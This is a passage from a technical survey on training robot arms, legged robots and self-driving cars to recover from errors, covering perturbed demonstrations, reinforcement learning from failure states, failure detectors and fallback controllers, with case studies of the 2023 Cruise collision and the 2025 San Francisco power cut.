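Σ̂ = average of (policy's action − expert's action)(policy's action − expert's action)ᵀ

Σ = (α/T) · Σ̂ / tr(Σ̂)

Σ is the covariance of the added noise, T is the number of steps, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and α is an estimate of the trained policy's total error. Σ̂ determines which joints receive more noise, and α determines the total amount. Suppose the policy typically disagrees with the expert by 2 degrees in one joint and 1 degree in another, independently. The diagonal entries of Σ̂ are then 4 and 1, which sum to 5. If α/T is 10, the noise has variances of 8 and 2, or typical sizes of about 2.8 and 1.4 degrees.

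DART relies on the expert being able to work well with a disturbed arm, which is tiring. It also needs a value for α before the final policy exists, so engineers have to find one by trial and error, with the expert present each time. Results from Simchowitz and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect spread-out demonstrations to help.

Wang and Kantor avoid disturbing the expert by recording clean corrections, as in HG-DAgger, and then generating noisy starting positions around them by computer. They calculate Σ̂ by comparing the policy's predictions with the recording. They can't set the overall size of the noise by letting the policy drive and measuring its distance from the recording, because the policy may take an equally good route on the other side of an obstacle.

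Instead, they mix the expert's action with the policy's. Theirs is a diffusion policy, so they can add some noise to the expert's recorded action and let the policy remove it. With a little noise the result stays close to the expert's action, and with a lot it is mostly the policy's own. They run the simulated arm at 13 noise levels and fit the distance x at which it settles from the recording:

x = W·s / (s + r(1 − s))

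Here s is the noise level from 0 to 1, r is how strongly the expert pulls relative to the policy, and W is the error when the policy has full control. At s = 1, x equals W. If r is 2, the arm settles a third of the way to W at s = 0.5. The squared length of W replaces α/T in DART's rule. Finally, a simple controller generates a path from each noisy position to a point slightly further along the recording.

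In a flat simulated task with a three-joint arm, cloning succeeded in 68.0% of attempts. HG-DAgger raised this to 79.9% after one round of corrections and 87.3% after five. Adding calibrated noise raised those rates to 82.0% and 89.3%, with an average gain of 2.8 percentage points across the rounds. Calibrated noise performed about as well as the best of several fixed noise levels, so its main benefit is avoiding the need to test several levels.

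On a more realistic simulated task, reaching a lever in a cluttered engine room, the success rate after one round was 68.8% with the noise and 57.4% with HG-DAgger. After two rounds, the rates were 63.4% and 58.1%. The standard errors were 4 to 6 percentage points, so the gain is uncertain. A planning program was the expert in both tasks. The method requires a simulator and a way to connect nearby positions safely.

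### Supervising only the end of the motion

*Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (Park and Lee, 2026) introduces PARS, a method that doesn't require drawing a path back. It applies to policies that use action chunking, here with 20 actions at a time. During training, PARS slightly changes the recorded readings of the arm's joints and gripper, but requires only the last ten predicted actions to match the demonstration. The policy has to learn how to get there in the first ten.

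Suppose a joint moves from 30 to 50 degrees in a demonstration, by 1 degree per step, and PARS changes the starting reading to 33. The targets for steps 11 to 20 are still 41 to 50 degrees, while steps 1 to 10 have no target in this example. Ordinary noise augmentation keeps the demonstrated sequence as the target for all 20 steps, which leaves no room for a correction. The PARS training loss is

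loss(all 20 steps, true readings) + λ · loss(steps 11 to 20, changed readings).

Park and Lee show that, for a squared-error loss and small random changes of up to δ in each reading, the second part adds a penalty of about (δ²/6)·‖J‖², where the matrix J describes how much the last ten steps change when the readings change. This penalty makes the end of the motion less sensitive to the arm's starting position, while the beginning can still adapt to it.

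Park and Lee tested six types of policy on 51 simulated tasks from the RLBench collection, with 100 demonstrations per task. These are the average success rates for three of them:

| Policy type | Demonstrations only | With ordinary noise | With PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 57.4% | 59.3% | 67.7% |
| Diffusion | 47.6% | 46.2% | 56.0% |
| Streaming flow | 49.8% | 46.7% | 61.6% |

Across all six types, PARS added between 6.7 and 11.8 percentage points. These figures probably overstate the gain because they use the best settings a search found for each task. With 50 test episodes and a true success rate of 60%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 7 points. If the search used the same episodes as the final score, the best of five equally good settings would look about 8 points better by chance. Each policy also comes from a single training run.

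In a separate test, Park and Lee measured recovery more directly. They collected states in which the ordinary policies had strayed furthest from the demonstrations and compared the motions that each policy predicted from there. With PARS, the predicted motion ended closer to the demonstrated positions than it started for four of the six policy types. For the two types based on diffusion, it ended further away than it started, but by less than without PARS. They measured only planned motions, so the test doesn't show whether the arm would have completed the task.

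### Choosing the shift and the path back

The methods differ most in how far they shift the recorded state and how they determine the way back:

| Method | Size of the shift | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| ChauffeurNet | Up to 0.5 m along each axis and 60° | Smooth curve to the recorded end point |
| Lao Siji, shifted recordings | Up to 1 m and a few degrees | The driver's recorded path |
| LaWanle, first pushes inside junctions | Up to 0.875 m and 2° | Path to the lane, drawn by a program with the map |
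| Policy-calibrated noise, flat task | About 4 to 5 typical steps per joint | Controller's path to a later recorded point |
| PARS | Chosen for each task | Free for 10 steps, then as demonstrated |

A shift can be too small to make a useful recovery example. In a separate *LaWanle* experiment, Gao and colleagues rotated the car towards the inside of the turn as it entered a junction. Two of the policies failed 2 of 44 turns that they otherwise passed when the rotation was 2 degrees, and 8 when it was 4 degrees. The first recovery data used heading pushes of at most 2 degrees inside junctions, so many of those pushes probably would not have made the policy fail. Later rounds used pushes of 2 to 15 degrees or 0.5 to 2 metres, but still gave no measurable gain over the longer control.

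Large shifts can be harmful too. In Wang and Kantor's flat task, the best fixed noise was 8 to 16 typical steps after the first round of corrections, but only 2 to 4 by the fourth. In the fifth round, noise of 16 steps gave 84.8% success, worse than no noise. As a policy improves, its errors shrink, and large shifts train it for states it rarely reaches. An engineer can measure deviations in the current policy's rollouts and adjust the shift after each round of training.

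Recovery examples must also be physically possible. A car that has to turn back through 60 degrees within two seconds needs a sideways acceleration of about 5 metres per second squared at 10 metres per second, even in a steady turn. At 20 metres per second it needs about 10, which is roughly the most that tyres can provide on a dry road. A limit on curvature alone doesn't rule out examples that need too much grip, because the same bend can be safe at low speed and impossible at high speed.

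A recovery path should copy only the parts of the recording that are still relevant. In *Lao Siji*, Gao and colleagues found that directly imitating the human recordings of the simulated training scenes lowered the score by 0.071. Once the policy reaches a position that the human never visited, the recording no longer matches its place, time or surrounding traffic. Their final recipe therefore takes only the driver's position within the lane from the recording.

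The influence of perturbed examples on training depends on both their number and their weight. ChauffeurNet gives each perturbed example a tenth of the weight of a real one. At that weight, perturbed examples would supply about 1% of the total weight if they made up a tenth of the data, and about 9% if there were as many of them as real ones. In one *LaWanle* comparison, raising the share of recovery data from a quarter to half of each batch lowered the HUGSIM pass rate from 44% to 35% and left the Odyssey result almost unchanged. Each figure comes from one training run, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

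### Shortcuts in altered data

A policy trained on reprojected images can learn to detect errors in the images instead of the car's deviation from its path. These errors grow with the size of the shift, so they show how far the car is from its recorded position, and Goff and colleagues found that policies exploited them. Such a policy may steer back perfectly in training but drift on a real road, where the camera image has no such errors. They reduced the problem by adding noise to the network that processes the images, which limited the information in its output to about 700 bits. They also tested policies in a simulator that produces its images differently, which helps to reveal any shortcut that remains.

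The navigation route provided another shortcut in *LaWanle*. The simulator supplied an accurate route during the pushes, so the policy could recover by following the route more closely and relying less on the road. When Gao and colleagues shifted the route by 1.75 metres, the policy's plan moved by 38% of the shift, twice as much as the control's. The routes in Odyssey lie metres off the lane at corners. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the policy had driven cleanly before the recovery training, it drove only 2 cleanly afterwards with Odyssey's route, but 11 with an accurate route. Training with shifted routes removed most of this dependence, but the policy still drove only 6 of the 12 turns cleanly with Odyssey's route.

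Even in unaltered data, a network can learn to rely on the car's past motion as a shortcut. Bansal and colleagues explain that a network may learn to stop at a stop sign only when the car's past positions already show it slowing down. When the network drives, the car never starts to slow down, so it never stops. They therefore gave the network only the car's current position, without its past positions, in half of the training examples.

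Altered robot data can also contain contradictions. In the engine-room task, Wang and Kantor changed the joint positions but kept the original camera images, which still showed the arm in its original position. They treat this as an approximation. A policy could in principle learn to correct only when the images and joint readings disagree, which they normally don't on a real arm.

### States that shifted recordings do not reach

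All these methods start from a recording of normal operation and shift the car or arm a short distance from its recorded path. They cover small errors of position and heading well, but not failures that change the rest of the scene. PARS changes the arm's readings but not the description of the objects, so it can teach an arm to return to its path but not to pick up a cup it has dropped. Reprojection cannot show how other drivers would react to a swerve. None of these examples includes a late sensor reading or a brake that responds slowly.

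The labels limit what the policy learns in the same way. The *Lao Siji* program corrects steering but never slows the car. With the final recipe and every variation of its training, the car caused a front collision in 12 to 18 of the 433 scenes, about as many as before the closed-loop stage. A hand-written rule based on openpilot's original estimate of the vehicle ahead prevented most other front collisions. Without the rule, the number of scenes with a front collision rose from 15 to 76.

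## Letting the policy practise from failure states

Shifted copies of walking recordings don't help a robot that is lying on its back, because that state is too far from anything in the recordings. In a simulator, an engineer can start the robot on the floor and let it learn to get up by trial and error, even if no expert can show it how. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the robot little of this practice, because it trains on the states that the policy visits, and a policy that walks well is rarely on the floor.

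### Why trial and error is not enough

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a policy may learn almost nothing about rare states. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises its expected reward. Each state's effect on that direction is weighted by how often the policy visits it, so a rare state has little effect even if the policy could improve a lot there.

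A task with only two states illustrates the problem. At first, the policy spends 80% of its time in one state and 20% in the other. What it learns in the first state makes it stay there more often, and the time it spends in the second falls to as little as one ten-millionth of the total. The average reward then barely changes for a very long time, because the policy gets almost no experience of the state where it still has something to learn.

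Long recoveries are harder still, because the policy may have to get many steps right before it earns any reward. In another of their examples, the goal is at the end of a row of 50 states, and in each state two of the three actions lead back and one leads forward. A policy that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal from the far end. If it starts next to the goal, it has a one in three chance of reaching it on its next move.

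### How starting states affect the guarantee

In a simulator, engineers can choose where training runs begin. Kakade and Langford call this choice the restart distribution, μ. They proved that a policy's shortfall in average reward, compared with the best possible policy, is at most

ε / (1 − γ)² · max over all states s of d*(s) / μ(s).

γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. ε is the most the policy could still gain per decision, on average, by choosing better actions in the states it visits during training. d*(s) is the share of time the best policy spends in state s, with later decisions again counting for less. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) calls the last factor the distribution mismatch coefficient. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) points out that this coefficient is finite only if the training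 starts include every state the best policy visits.

The bound holds for any starting states in use, so it also applies to a test that always starts off course. Suppose there are only two states, "off course" and "in lane", and the best policy gets back after two decisions. With γ = 0.9, the first decision has a weight of 0.1 and the second 0.09. The best policy therefore spends 0.19 of its weighted time off course and 0.81 in the lane. The coefficient is the larger of the two ratios:

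| Training runs that start off course | Ratio for "off course" | Ratio for "in lane" | Mismatch coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 190 | 0.81 | 190 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 100% | 0.19 | Infinite | Infinite |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.001, the shortfall is at most 0.16 when half the runs start off course. When only 0.1% do, the bound is 19, which is useless because the shortfall cannot exceed 1. A coefficient of 190 makes a small ε weak evidence of good recovery, since mistakes in one run out of a thousand hardly change an average, but it doesn't prove that the policy recovers badly.

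The last row shows why some runs should still start in the lane. If every run starts off course and the policy never gets back, it never practises ordinary driving. Kakade and Langford also give a tighter version of the bound, based on the states the policy visits during training, and this version stays finite if the policy gets back to the lane.

Spreading the starts evenly over all states is rarely practical. It limits the coefficient to the number of states, but a robot with 23 joints has so many possible poses that this limit is too large to be useful. Kakade and Langford suggest choosing starts using prior knowledge of the states that a good policy tends to visit. For recovery, these include the failures themselves and the states on the way back from them.

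### Setting up the practice

1. Choose failure states as starting points, as for a recovery test. The simulator can also generate them, for example by dropping the robot in a random pose. Add some states from partway through a recovery.
2. Vary these states at random, along with the robot's mass, the friction of the ground, the sensor noise and the delays.
3. Let the run continue after a failure instead of resetting the simulator.
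4. Reward progress towards normal operation and then normal operation itself, with penalties for violent movements and hard impacts.
5. Mix these runs with ordinary ones until the end of training, so that the policy doesn't forget how to recover.

*ROOF* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a schedule of this kind to teach a humanoid robot to get up from beneath obstacles such as tables. In the first stage, all runs took place on open ground. Only 20% started with the robot lying down, while 40% started partway up and 40% close to standing. The second stage raised the share lying down to 40%, and from then on runs also continued after a failed attempt. In the final stage, half of the runs stayed on open ground, and in the other half the robot lay beneath a plate.

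Even when training starts in the right states, the policy needs a reward for partial progress towards standing that doesn't prescribe the route. Lu and colleagues measured how far the robot's body parts still had to move to get clear of the plate, and gave a reward each time this distance fell to a new low for the run. Because only new lows counted, the robot could not keep collecting the reward by moving in and out. The policy recovered in 88.5% of simulated trials beneath plates that it could only lift, compared with 18.9% without this reward.

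### Four-legged robots

Legged robots are the clearest success for this approach. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues at ETH Zurich used it to train a policy in simulation for ANYmal, a dog-sized four-legged robot. They then placed the real robot in nine random poses, one of them almost upside down. It turned itself upright every time, but nine trials are only enough to show that its true success rate is above about 72%, with 95% confidence.

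Their simulator included a neural network that predicted the joint motors' torque, which they trained on less than four minutes of data from the real robot. Walking policies trained with two simpler motor models could not take a single step on the real robot without falling.

In *Robust Recovery Controller for a Quadrupedal Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwangbo and Hutter (2019) trained separate policies for righting, standing up and walking, and a fourth network to choose between them. Walking runs started near a standing pose and ended if the robot fell. In righting runs, the robot was dropped from half a metre with its joints in random positions, and the run ended only when time ran out.

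In 50 tests from arbitrary fallen poses, the real robot got upright within 5 seconds every time. In another 50 tests, the researchers disturbed it while it walked or stood. It fell more than 100 times in total and failed to recover three times. Three failures in 100 falls would support a true recovery rate above about 92%. The robot failed to right itself when a joint had turned through a full circle or more, which had hardly ever happened in the simulated practice.

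A policy also can't recover reliably if its inputs are accurate only in normal operation. Lee and colleagues found that their robot's usual software misjudged the height of its body badly when it was lying down, because the software estimated height from the feet touching the floor. As a result, the fourth network sometimes switched to walking while the robot was still on the ground. They fixed this by training another network to estimate height from the body's tilt and the joint positions.

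### Humanoid robots

Humanoids fall more easily and have more ways to land. At the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition for disaster-response robots, robots fell in 26 of 46 trials and needed a person's help to recover in 25 of those. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites these figures as a reason for learning recovery by trial and error.

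He and colleagues trained a medium-sized humanoid, the Unitree G1, in two stages. In the first, a policy learned to get the robot up from one fixed pose, with few restrictions on speed or force. The resulting motion took less than a second and was too violent for a real robot. In the second, a new policy learned to follow the same motion at an eighth of the speed, from many poses and on varied ground. To generate the poses, they dropped the simulated robot from half a metre and let it settle for 10 seconds. They collected 20,000 poses on its back and 20,000 on its front, and kept half of each set for testing.

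Varying the starting pose made a large difference on the test poses:

| Simulated task | Trained from varied poses | Trained from one pose |
|---|---|---|
| Getting up from the back | 95.3% | 65.4% |
| Rolling from front to back | 94.4% | 37.3% |
| Getting up from the front, by rolling over first | 92.1% | 30.3% |

He and colleagues then tested the real robot on six surfaces, including concrete, wet grass and snow. With the learned policy, it got up from its back in 78.3% of trials, compared with 41.7% with the manufacturer's controller, and rolled over from its front in 98.3%. The manufacturer's controller cannot get up from the front. The learned policy sometimes slipped on snow or placed its feet badly on a slope. *HiFAR* (2025) reports that a real humanoid succeeded in all 20 trials from the back and all 20 from the front. Those 40 successes support a success rate above about 93%, but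 only for those two starting positions.

More recent work uses harder starting positions. Lu and colleagues tested their policy on a real G1 robot in seven scenes with obstacles, some with furniture or several objects that were not in training. It recovered in 95 of 150 attempts, or 63%. In simulation, it had recovered in 98.6% of trials that started with the robot beneath loose plates of random size, mass and position. The real scenes were more varied than the simulated ones, so simulator errors alone don't explain the drop.

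How researchers define success also matters. *UniReLo* (2026) counts a recovery only if the robot gets up, walks on as commanded and does not fall again before the test ends. In one failure on real hardware, the robot kept making getting-up movements after it was upright, until it lost its balance. A test that stopped when the robot was first upright would have counted this as a success.

A robot may also damage itself while getting up. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) therefore marks recoveries in which the upper body hit something dangerously, and concludes that the success rate alone does not describe safety. Its tests on stairs and platforms had only five trials per setting. Practice cannot teach a policy to avoid an obstacle it cannot detect. In *Test-Time Motion Steering for Perceptive Humanoid Fall Recovery* (2026), a policy without a depth camera rolled into a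 nearby wall, while one with a depth camera started towards the wall but then turned away.

### Driving in risky scenes

For cars, researchers have mostly combined reinforcement learning with imitation. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), from Waymo, trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in cities and added simple rewards. The researchers grouped the test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone could do well in the easy scenarios, which the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest ones, the combined method reduced failures by more than 38% compared with imitation alone.

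This pattern fits the argument about rare states, since the gain was significant where there were the fewest recordings. However, the failure count doesn't separate avoiding trouble from recovering from it. A policy could fail less often by keeping farther from other cars and still be unable to return to its lane after a skid.

*RAD* (2025) moved this kind of training into reconstructions of real streets, like those in AlpaSim. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as many small, soft-edged blobs. According to *Learning-based 3D Reconstruction in Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 survey, one part of RAD's planner learns from expert data, which keeps its actions stable, and the other learns by reinforcement and can explore manoeuvres that the experts never made. Training starts from high-risk situations reconstructed in the simulator.

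Unlike the path-back labels used to train openpilot, a reward is available in any state the simulator can represent, however far off course the car is.

The other road users in RAD replay their recorded movements, so they cannot react to the policy. If the policy brakes hard to regain control, a replayed car behind may hit it, although a real driver might have slowed down. The policy could then learn to avoid braking that would have been safe on the road.

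### Learning from real attempts

The cloth, liquids and small parts that robot arms handle are difficult to simulate, so Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, had its model π*0.6 learn from real attempts. *π*0.6* (2025) describes it as a vision-language-action model, meaning that, like OpenVLA-OFT, it acts on camera images and written instructions. The model's training method, RECAP, uses demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections.

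RECAP first trains a value function, a network that estimates how well a task is going in each state. It uses these estimates to calculate the advantage of each recorded action, which is how much better the action was than the policy's expected performance from that state. It then converts the advantage into a yes-or-no label and trains the policy by supervised learning, with the label as an extra input. When the policy runs on the robot, it receives the "yes" label, so it favours actions that had a positive advantage.

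Suppose a gripper knocks a cup sideways and a person then steers it back. The value estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.3 during the knock and rises to 0.7 during the correction. RECAP can keep both parts, labelling the knock "no" and the correction "yes". Plain behavior cloning would have to discard the knock or learn to copy it. According to *ExToken* (2026), which summarises the method, RECAP can use suboptimal runs in this way and repeat the process with newly collected experience.

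Practice on the real robot avoids the main weakness of simulated practice, which is inaccurate physics. But RECAP does not change which states the robot reaches, so engineers still have to keep old failures or stage new ones as the policy improves. The value function is also trained on few examples of rare failures, so its labels are probably least reliable for them.

### Errors in the simulator

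Getting up and crashing involve contact between many surfaces at once, and simulators often simplify these contacts to save time. He et al. trained one policy with a simplified model of the robot's outer shape. In simulation, it got up in 94% of trials even when they tested it with the full shape. On the real robot, it failed in all five trials on flat ground. If the true success rate on the real robot had been 94%, the probability of five straight failures would have been less than one in a million.

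Random variation helps with errors whose size engineers can roughly estimate. Lee and colleagues varied the masses of the robot's parts by up to 10% and the friction coefficient between 0.8 and 2.0. That range leaves out ice, so the policy had no practice on it. Variation also doesn't add effects that the simulator leaves out. If a simulated car's tyres always regain grip at the same rate, changing the car's weight will not teach the policy about tyres that regain it more slowly.

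Many simulated failures are also easier than real ones because they start at rest. He and colleagues let each fallen pose settle before the policy took over, while a robot that has just tripped is still moving. In *ReLoco*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore also pushed the robot during simulated walking, so that the policy had to recover while the robot was still moving. In simulated trials, the policy got up from settled poses 96.8% of the time, and recovered and resumed walking after pushes 97.0% of the time.

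### Stopping instead of recovering

A reward can make doing nothing the best choice. Suppose a car earns 10 for getting back to its lane and finishing the drive, loses 100 for a crash, and gets 0 for stopping. Steering back has a higher expected reward than stopping only if the crash probability is below 10/110, or about 9%. An untrained policy crashes more often than that, so it may learn to stop before it has practised enough to steer back safely. Starting more runs off course would not help then, because the car would stop in those runs too.

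When Lee and colleagues trained the ANYmal robot with full-strength penalties for force and jerky movement from the beginning, it learned to stop moving. They then started the penalties near zero and increased them during training. They also capped the penalty for each error, because without a cap the robot often scored better by ending the run early than by exploring.

The same approach could work for a car, with a smaller crash penalty in early simulated training and the full penalty later. The reward for stopping should also depend on where the car stops. Stopping on the hard shoulder could earn a small reward, but stopping in a junction should carry almost the same penalty as a crash.

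### Keeping ordinary skill

Practising recovery can make a policy worse at normal operation, because its network and training time are limited. A perfect policy would not face this trade-off, since it would choose the best action in every state. Kakade and Langford warn that the policy that does best from the starting states used in training may do poorly from ordinary ones. They suggest drawing a share β of the starting states from normal operation and the rest from a wider set.

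Lee and colleagues trained separate policies partly for this reason. In their experience, a single policy trained on several tasks slipped often and moved too cautiously. Fu and colleagues instead trained one policy for both walking and getting up. During training, the policy earned walking rewards while the robot's torso was upright and at least 0.9 metres high, and getting-up rewards otherwise. They also rescaled the advantages separately for walking and getting up, so that large differences in one would not obscure those in the other. With this policy, a real 64.5-kilogram humanoid, Tiangong 3.0, walked, ran, and got up and kept walking after falls.

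There is no general rule for what share of training runs should start from failure states. In the two-state example, the coefficient is smallest when 19% of runs start off course, but this share depends on how long recovery takes and which states the test uses. An engineer can train with several shares, such as 10%, 25% and 50%, and compare the ordinary success rate and the recovery rate. The recovery test also needs to include unfamiliar types of failure, such as falls on a staircase for a robot that has practised only on flat ground.

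## Deciding when a separate fallback should take over

A policy trained to recover will still meet failures that its training didn't cover. Many designs therefore add a fallback, which is a separate routine, controller or person that takes over where the main policy is unreliable. This requires a detector to trigger the switch and a dependable fallback.

### Detecting an unfamiliar state

Disagreement between several models is one sign of an unfamiliar state. Engineers train, say, five steering networks on the same recordings, each from different random starting weights. The networks agree where the recordings determine the answer and often disagree elsewhere. On a steering scale from −1 to 1, commands of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 have a standard deviation of about 0.006, while commands of −0.35, −0.30, −0.10, 0.05 and 0.20 have a standard deviation of about 0.21. The "doubt" that Kelly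 and colleagues recorded in HG-DAgger is a measure of this kind.

Networks trained on the same data can also have the same weaknesses and output the same wrong command. Their commands can differ even when nothing is wrong, for example if some would pass a parked van and others would wait behind it.

Another sign is distance from the training data. A network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, z, called features. Engineers compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of these features over the training images and score a new image by

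D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a new image is 5 units from the mean in both. They contribute 25 and 0.25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, D², so the same change counts for more in a feature that normally varies less. This score needs only one network, but it measures how unusual an image is, which may be only weakly related to whether the policy will fail. Harmless snow beside a clear road could score high, while a dangerous small object in the lane could score low.

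Either score needs a threshold, which engineers can set from normal driving using conformal calibration. They record n normal episodes that were not used in training and note the highest score in each. They then set the threshold at the k-th smallest of these n values, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. A new episode from the same conditions raises a false alarm with a probability of at most α, averaged over the possible calibration sets. The method needs at least 99 episodes for α = 1% and at least 999 for α = 0.1%.

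Using the highest score in each episode matters because the detector checks every decision. At 20 decisions a second, a 30-second episode has 600 checks. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, more than 99% of normal episodes would contain at least one.

The calibration says nothing about how many off-nominal states the detector catches. Measuring that takes a separate test that starts from such states.

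### What an alarm is worth

Suppose 1 episode in 1,000 goes off-nominal, and a detector catches 90% of these but also raises a false alarm in 1% of normal episodes. In 100,000 episodes it gives these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 off-nominal episodes | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 normal episodes | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% with the detection rate unchanged. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but also misses more off-nominal episodes. For example, a higher threshold might catch 60% of them and raise false alarms in 0.05% of normal episodes. About 55% of its alarms would be correct, but it would miss 40 off-nominal episodes instead of 10.

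The best threshold depends on what the fallback does when nothing is wrong. Suppose the main policy recovers from 30% of off-nominal states and the fallback from 60%. The lower threshold then prevents 27 failures in 100,000 episodes (90 × 0.3), and the higher one prevents 18. Each false alarm also carries some chance that the fallback itself causes a failure:

| Chance that the fallback causes a failure on a false alarm | Net failures prevented, lower threshold | Net failures prevented, higher threshold |
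|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26 | 18 |
| 1% | 17 | 17.5 |
| 5% | −23 | 15.5 |

At the lower threshold, the detector does more harm than good once that chance exceeds 2.7%. A drastic response, such as stopping in the road, therefore needs a high threshold, but the same car can also use a low threshold for a mild response, such as slowing down.

As the main policy improves, a smaller share of the alarms are real. If retraining cuts off-nominal episodes to 1 in 10,000, only about 0.9% of the same detector's alarms are correct. Staff who answer about 100 false alarms for each real one will probably start to dismiss all of them.

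### A verified controller or a learned one

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex, high-performing controller with a simple one whose behaviour engineers can verify. A monitor lets the complex controller act only while the system stays in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller can bring it back without breaking a safety limit. This test does not depend on whether a state is familiar.

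A car approaching an obstacle at 18 miles per hour needs about 8.1 metres to stop if a simple controller brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The monitor must also allow for what the policy could do before the next check. If the policy accelerated at 3 metres per second squared for a twentieth of a second, the car would cover another 0.4 metres and then need 8.4 metres to stop. The simple controller therefore has to take over when the obstacle is about 8.8 metres away, and this rule doesn't require verifying the neural network that drives the rest of the time.

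The proof holds only if the measurements and the model behind it are accurate. On a wet road with half the grip, the car needs twice the distance, so the monitor would act too late. An obstacle that the sensors miss doesn't trigger the monitor. For more complicated systems, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that always shrinks under the simple controller, and define the region by a limit on its value. That region can be much smaller than the true set of recoverable states, and the monitor then interrupts the main policy more often than necessary.

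There is no simple verified controller for a gripper tangled in cloth. Recovery RL, which Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns both when to switch to a fallback and how the fallback should act. It first trains a risk estimate on recorded examples of constraint violations, such as collisions. The risk of an action is the expected value of γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor below 1 and k is the number of steps until a violation. A run without a violation counts as zero. If the main policy proposes an action whose risk exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy, trained to reduce the risk, acts instead.

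With γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3, the switch happens when a crash is certain to happen within 11 steps, or about half a second at 20 decisions a second. It also happens when there is a 35% chance of a crash at the next step. During training, the main policy's data pairs each rejected proposal with the result of the recovery action that replaced it. The main policy therefore receives only the recovery action's reward for a risky proposal, and it learns to make fewer of them.

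Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks and a physical robot, where it balanced successes against violations better than five earlier methods. The method needs examples of violations, and its risk estimate is probably least accurate for kinds of violation missing from those examples, in which case the fallback lacks data on the same rare failures as the policy it protects.

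### The Cruise collision

Stopping or handing control to a person can also fail in practice, though both seem simpler. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the crash, and filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024).

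According to Exponent, the car began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. It ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a collision subsystem chose whether the car would stay put or use its fallback of pulling out of traffic, based on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. Exponent traced the wrong choice to the subsystem's inputs. The subsystem located the impact from the positions of tracked objects just before the collision. The relevant laser scanners could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the subsystem placed her beside the car and registered a side impact. It therefore chose to pull over, whereas a frontal impact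 would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map marked the edge of that lane wrongly.

The dragging ended when a cruder fallback, the car's fault monitoring, stopped the car because the pedestrian's body was making one rear wheel turn differently from the others. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, after the pullover had begun. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for them. He suggests that public criticism of earlier robotaxis stranded in traffic may have encouraged a design that moved off so quickly.

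The main uncertainty is whether hand-written rules or a learned model chose the car's response. Exponent says the car used a deep-learning model to predict other road users' movements. Its partly redacted account of the collision response mentions thresholds, severity levels and prescribed manoeuvres, which suggest hand-written rules, but it is unclear whether any part was learned. The case is therefore not evidence that a learned policy recovers badly. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so the case is good evidence that a recovery routine can do serious harm when its inputs are wrong.

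Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise in the most favourable light possible. This caution matters more for the claim that a reasonable human driver would probably also have hit the pedestrian than for the stated cause of the dragging, which reflects badly on Cruise.

One crash isn't enough to tell how often the fault would recur. After about three weeks of searching old driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles, so at that rate they would have had 0.05 to 0.5 such collisions on average. Simulated trials that began with a pedestrian on the ground in front of the car might have found the fault earlier, but someone would have had to think of that scenario. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical"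 when they discussed tracking a pedestrian through such an impact.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said that its update would have kept the car stationary.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests formed a backlog, and some cars stood waiting for an answer.

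In a filing to the regulator, Waymo reports no notable problems in the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended service. A queue can grow quickly once requests exceed capacity. For example, if 12 requests arrived each minute and staff could answer only 10, 110 cars would be waiting after 55 minutes, and the next one would have to wait 11 minutes.

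A false-alarm rate measured on ordinary days would not have predicted this, because the power cut put cars all over the city in the same unusual situation at once. A staff sized for the average hour is too small when that happens. Waymo says it set up the confirmation requests during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

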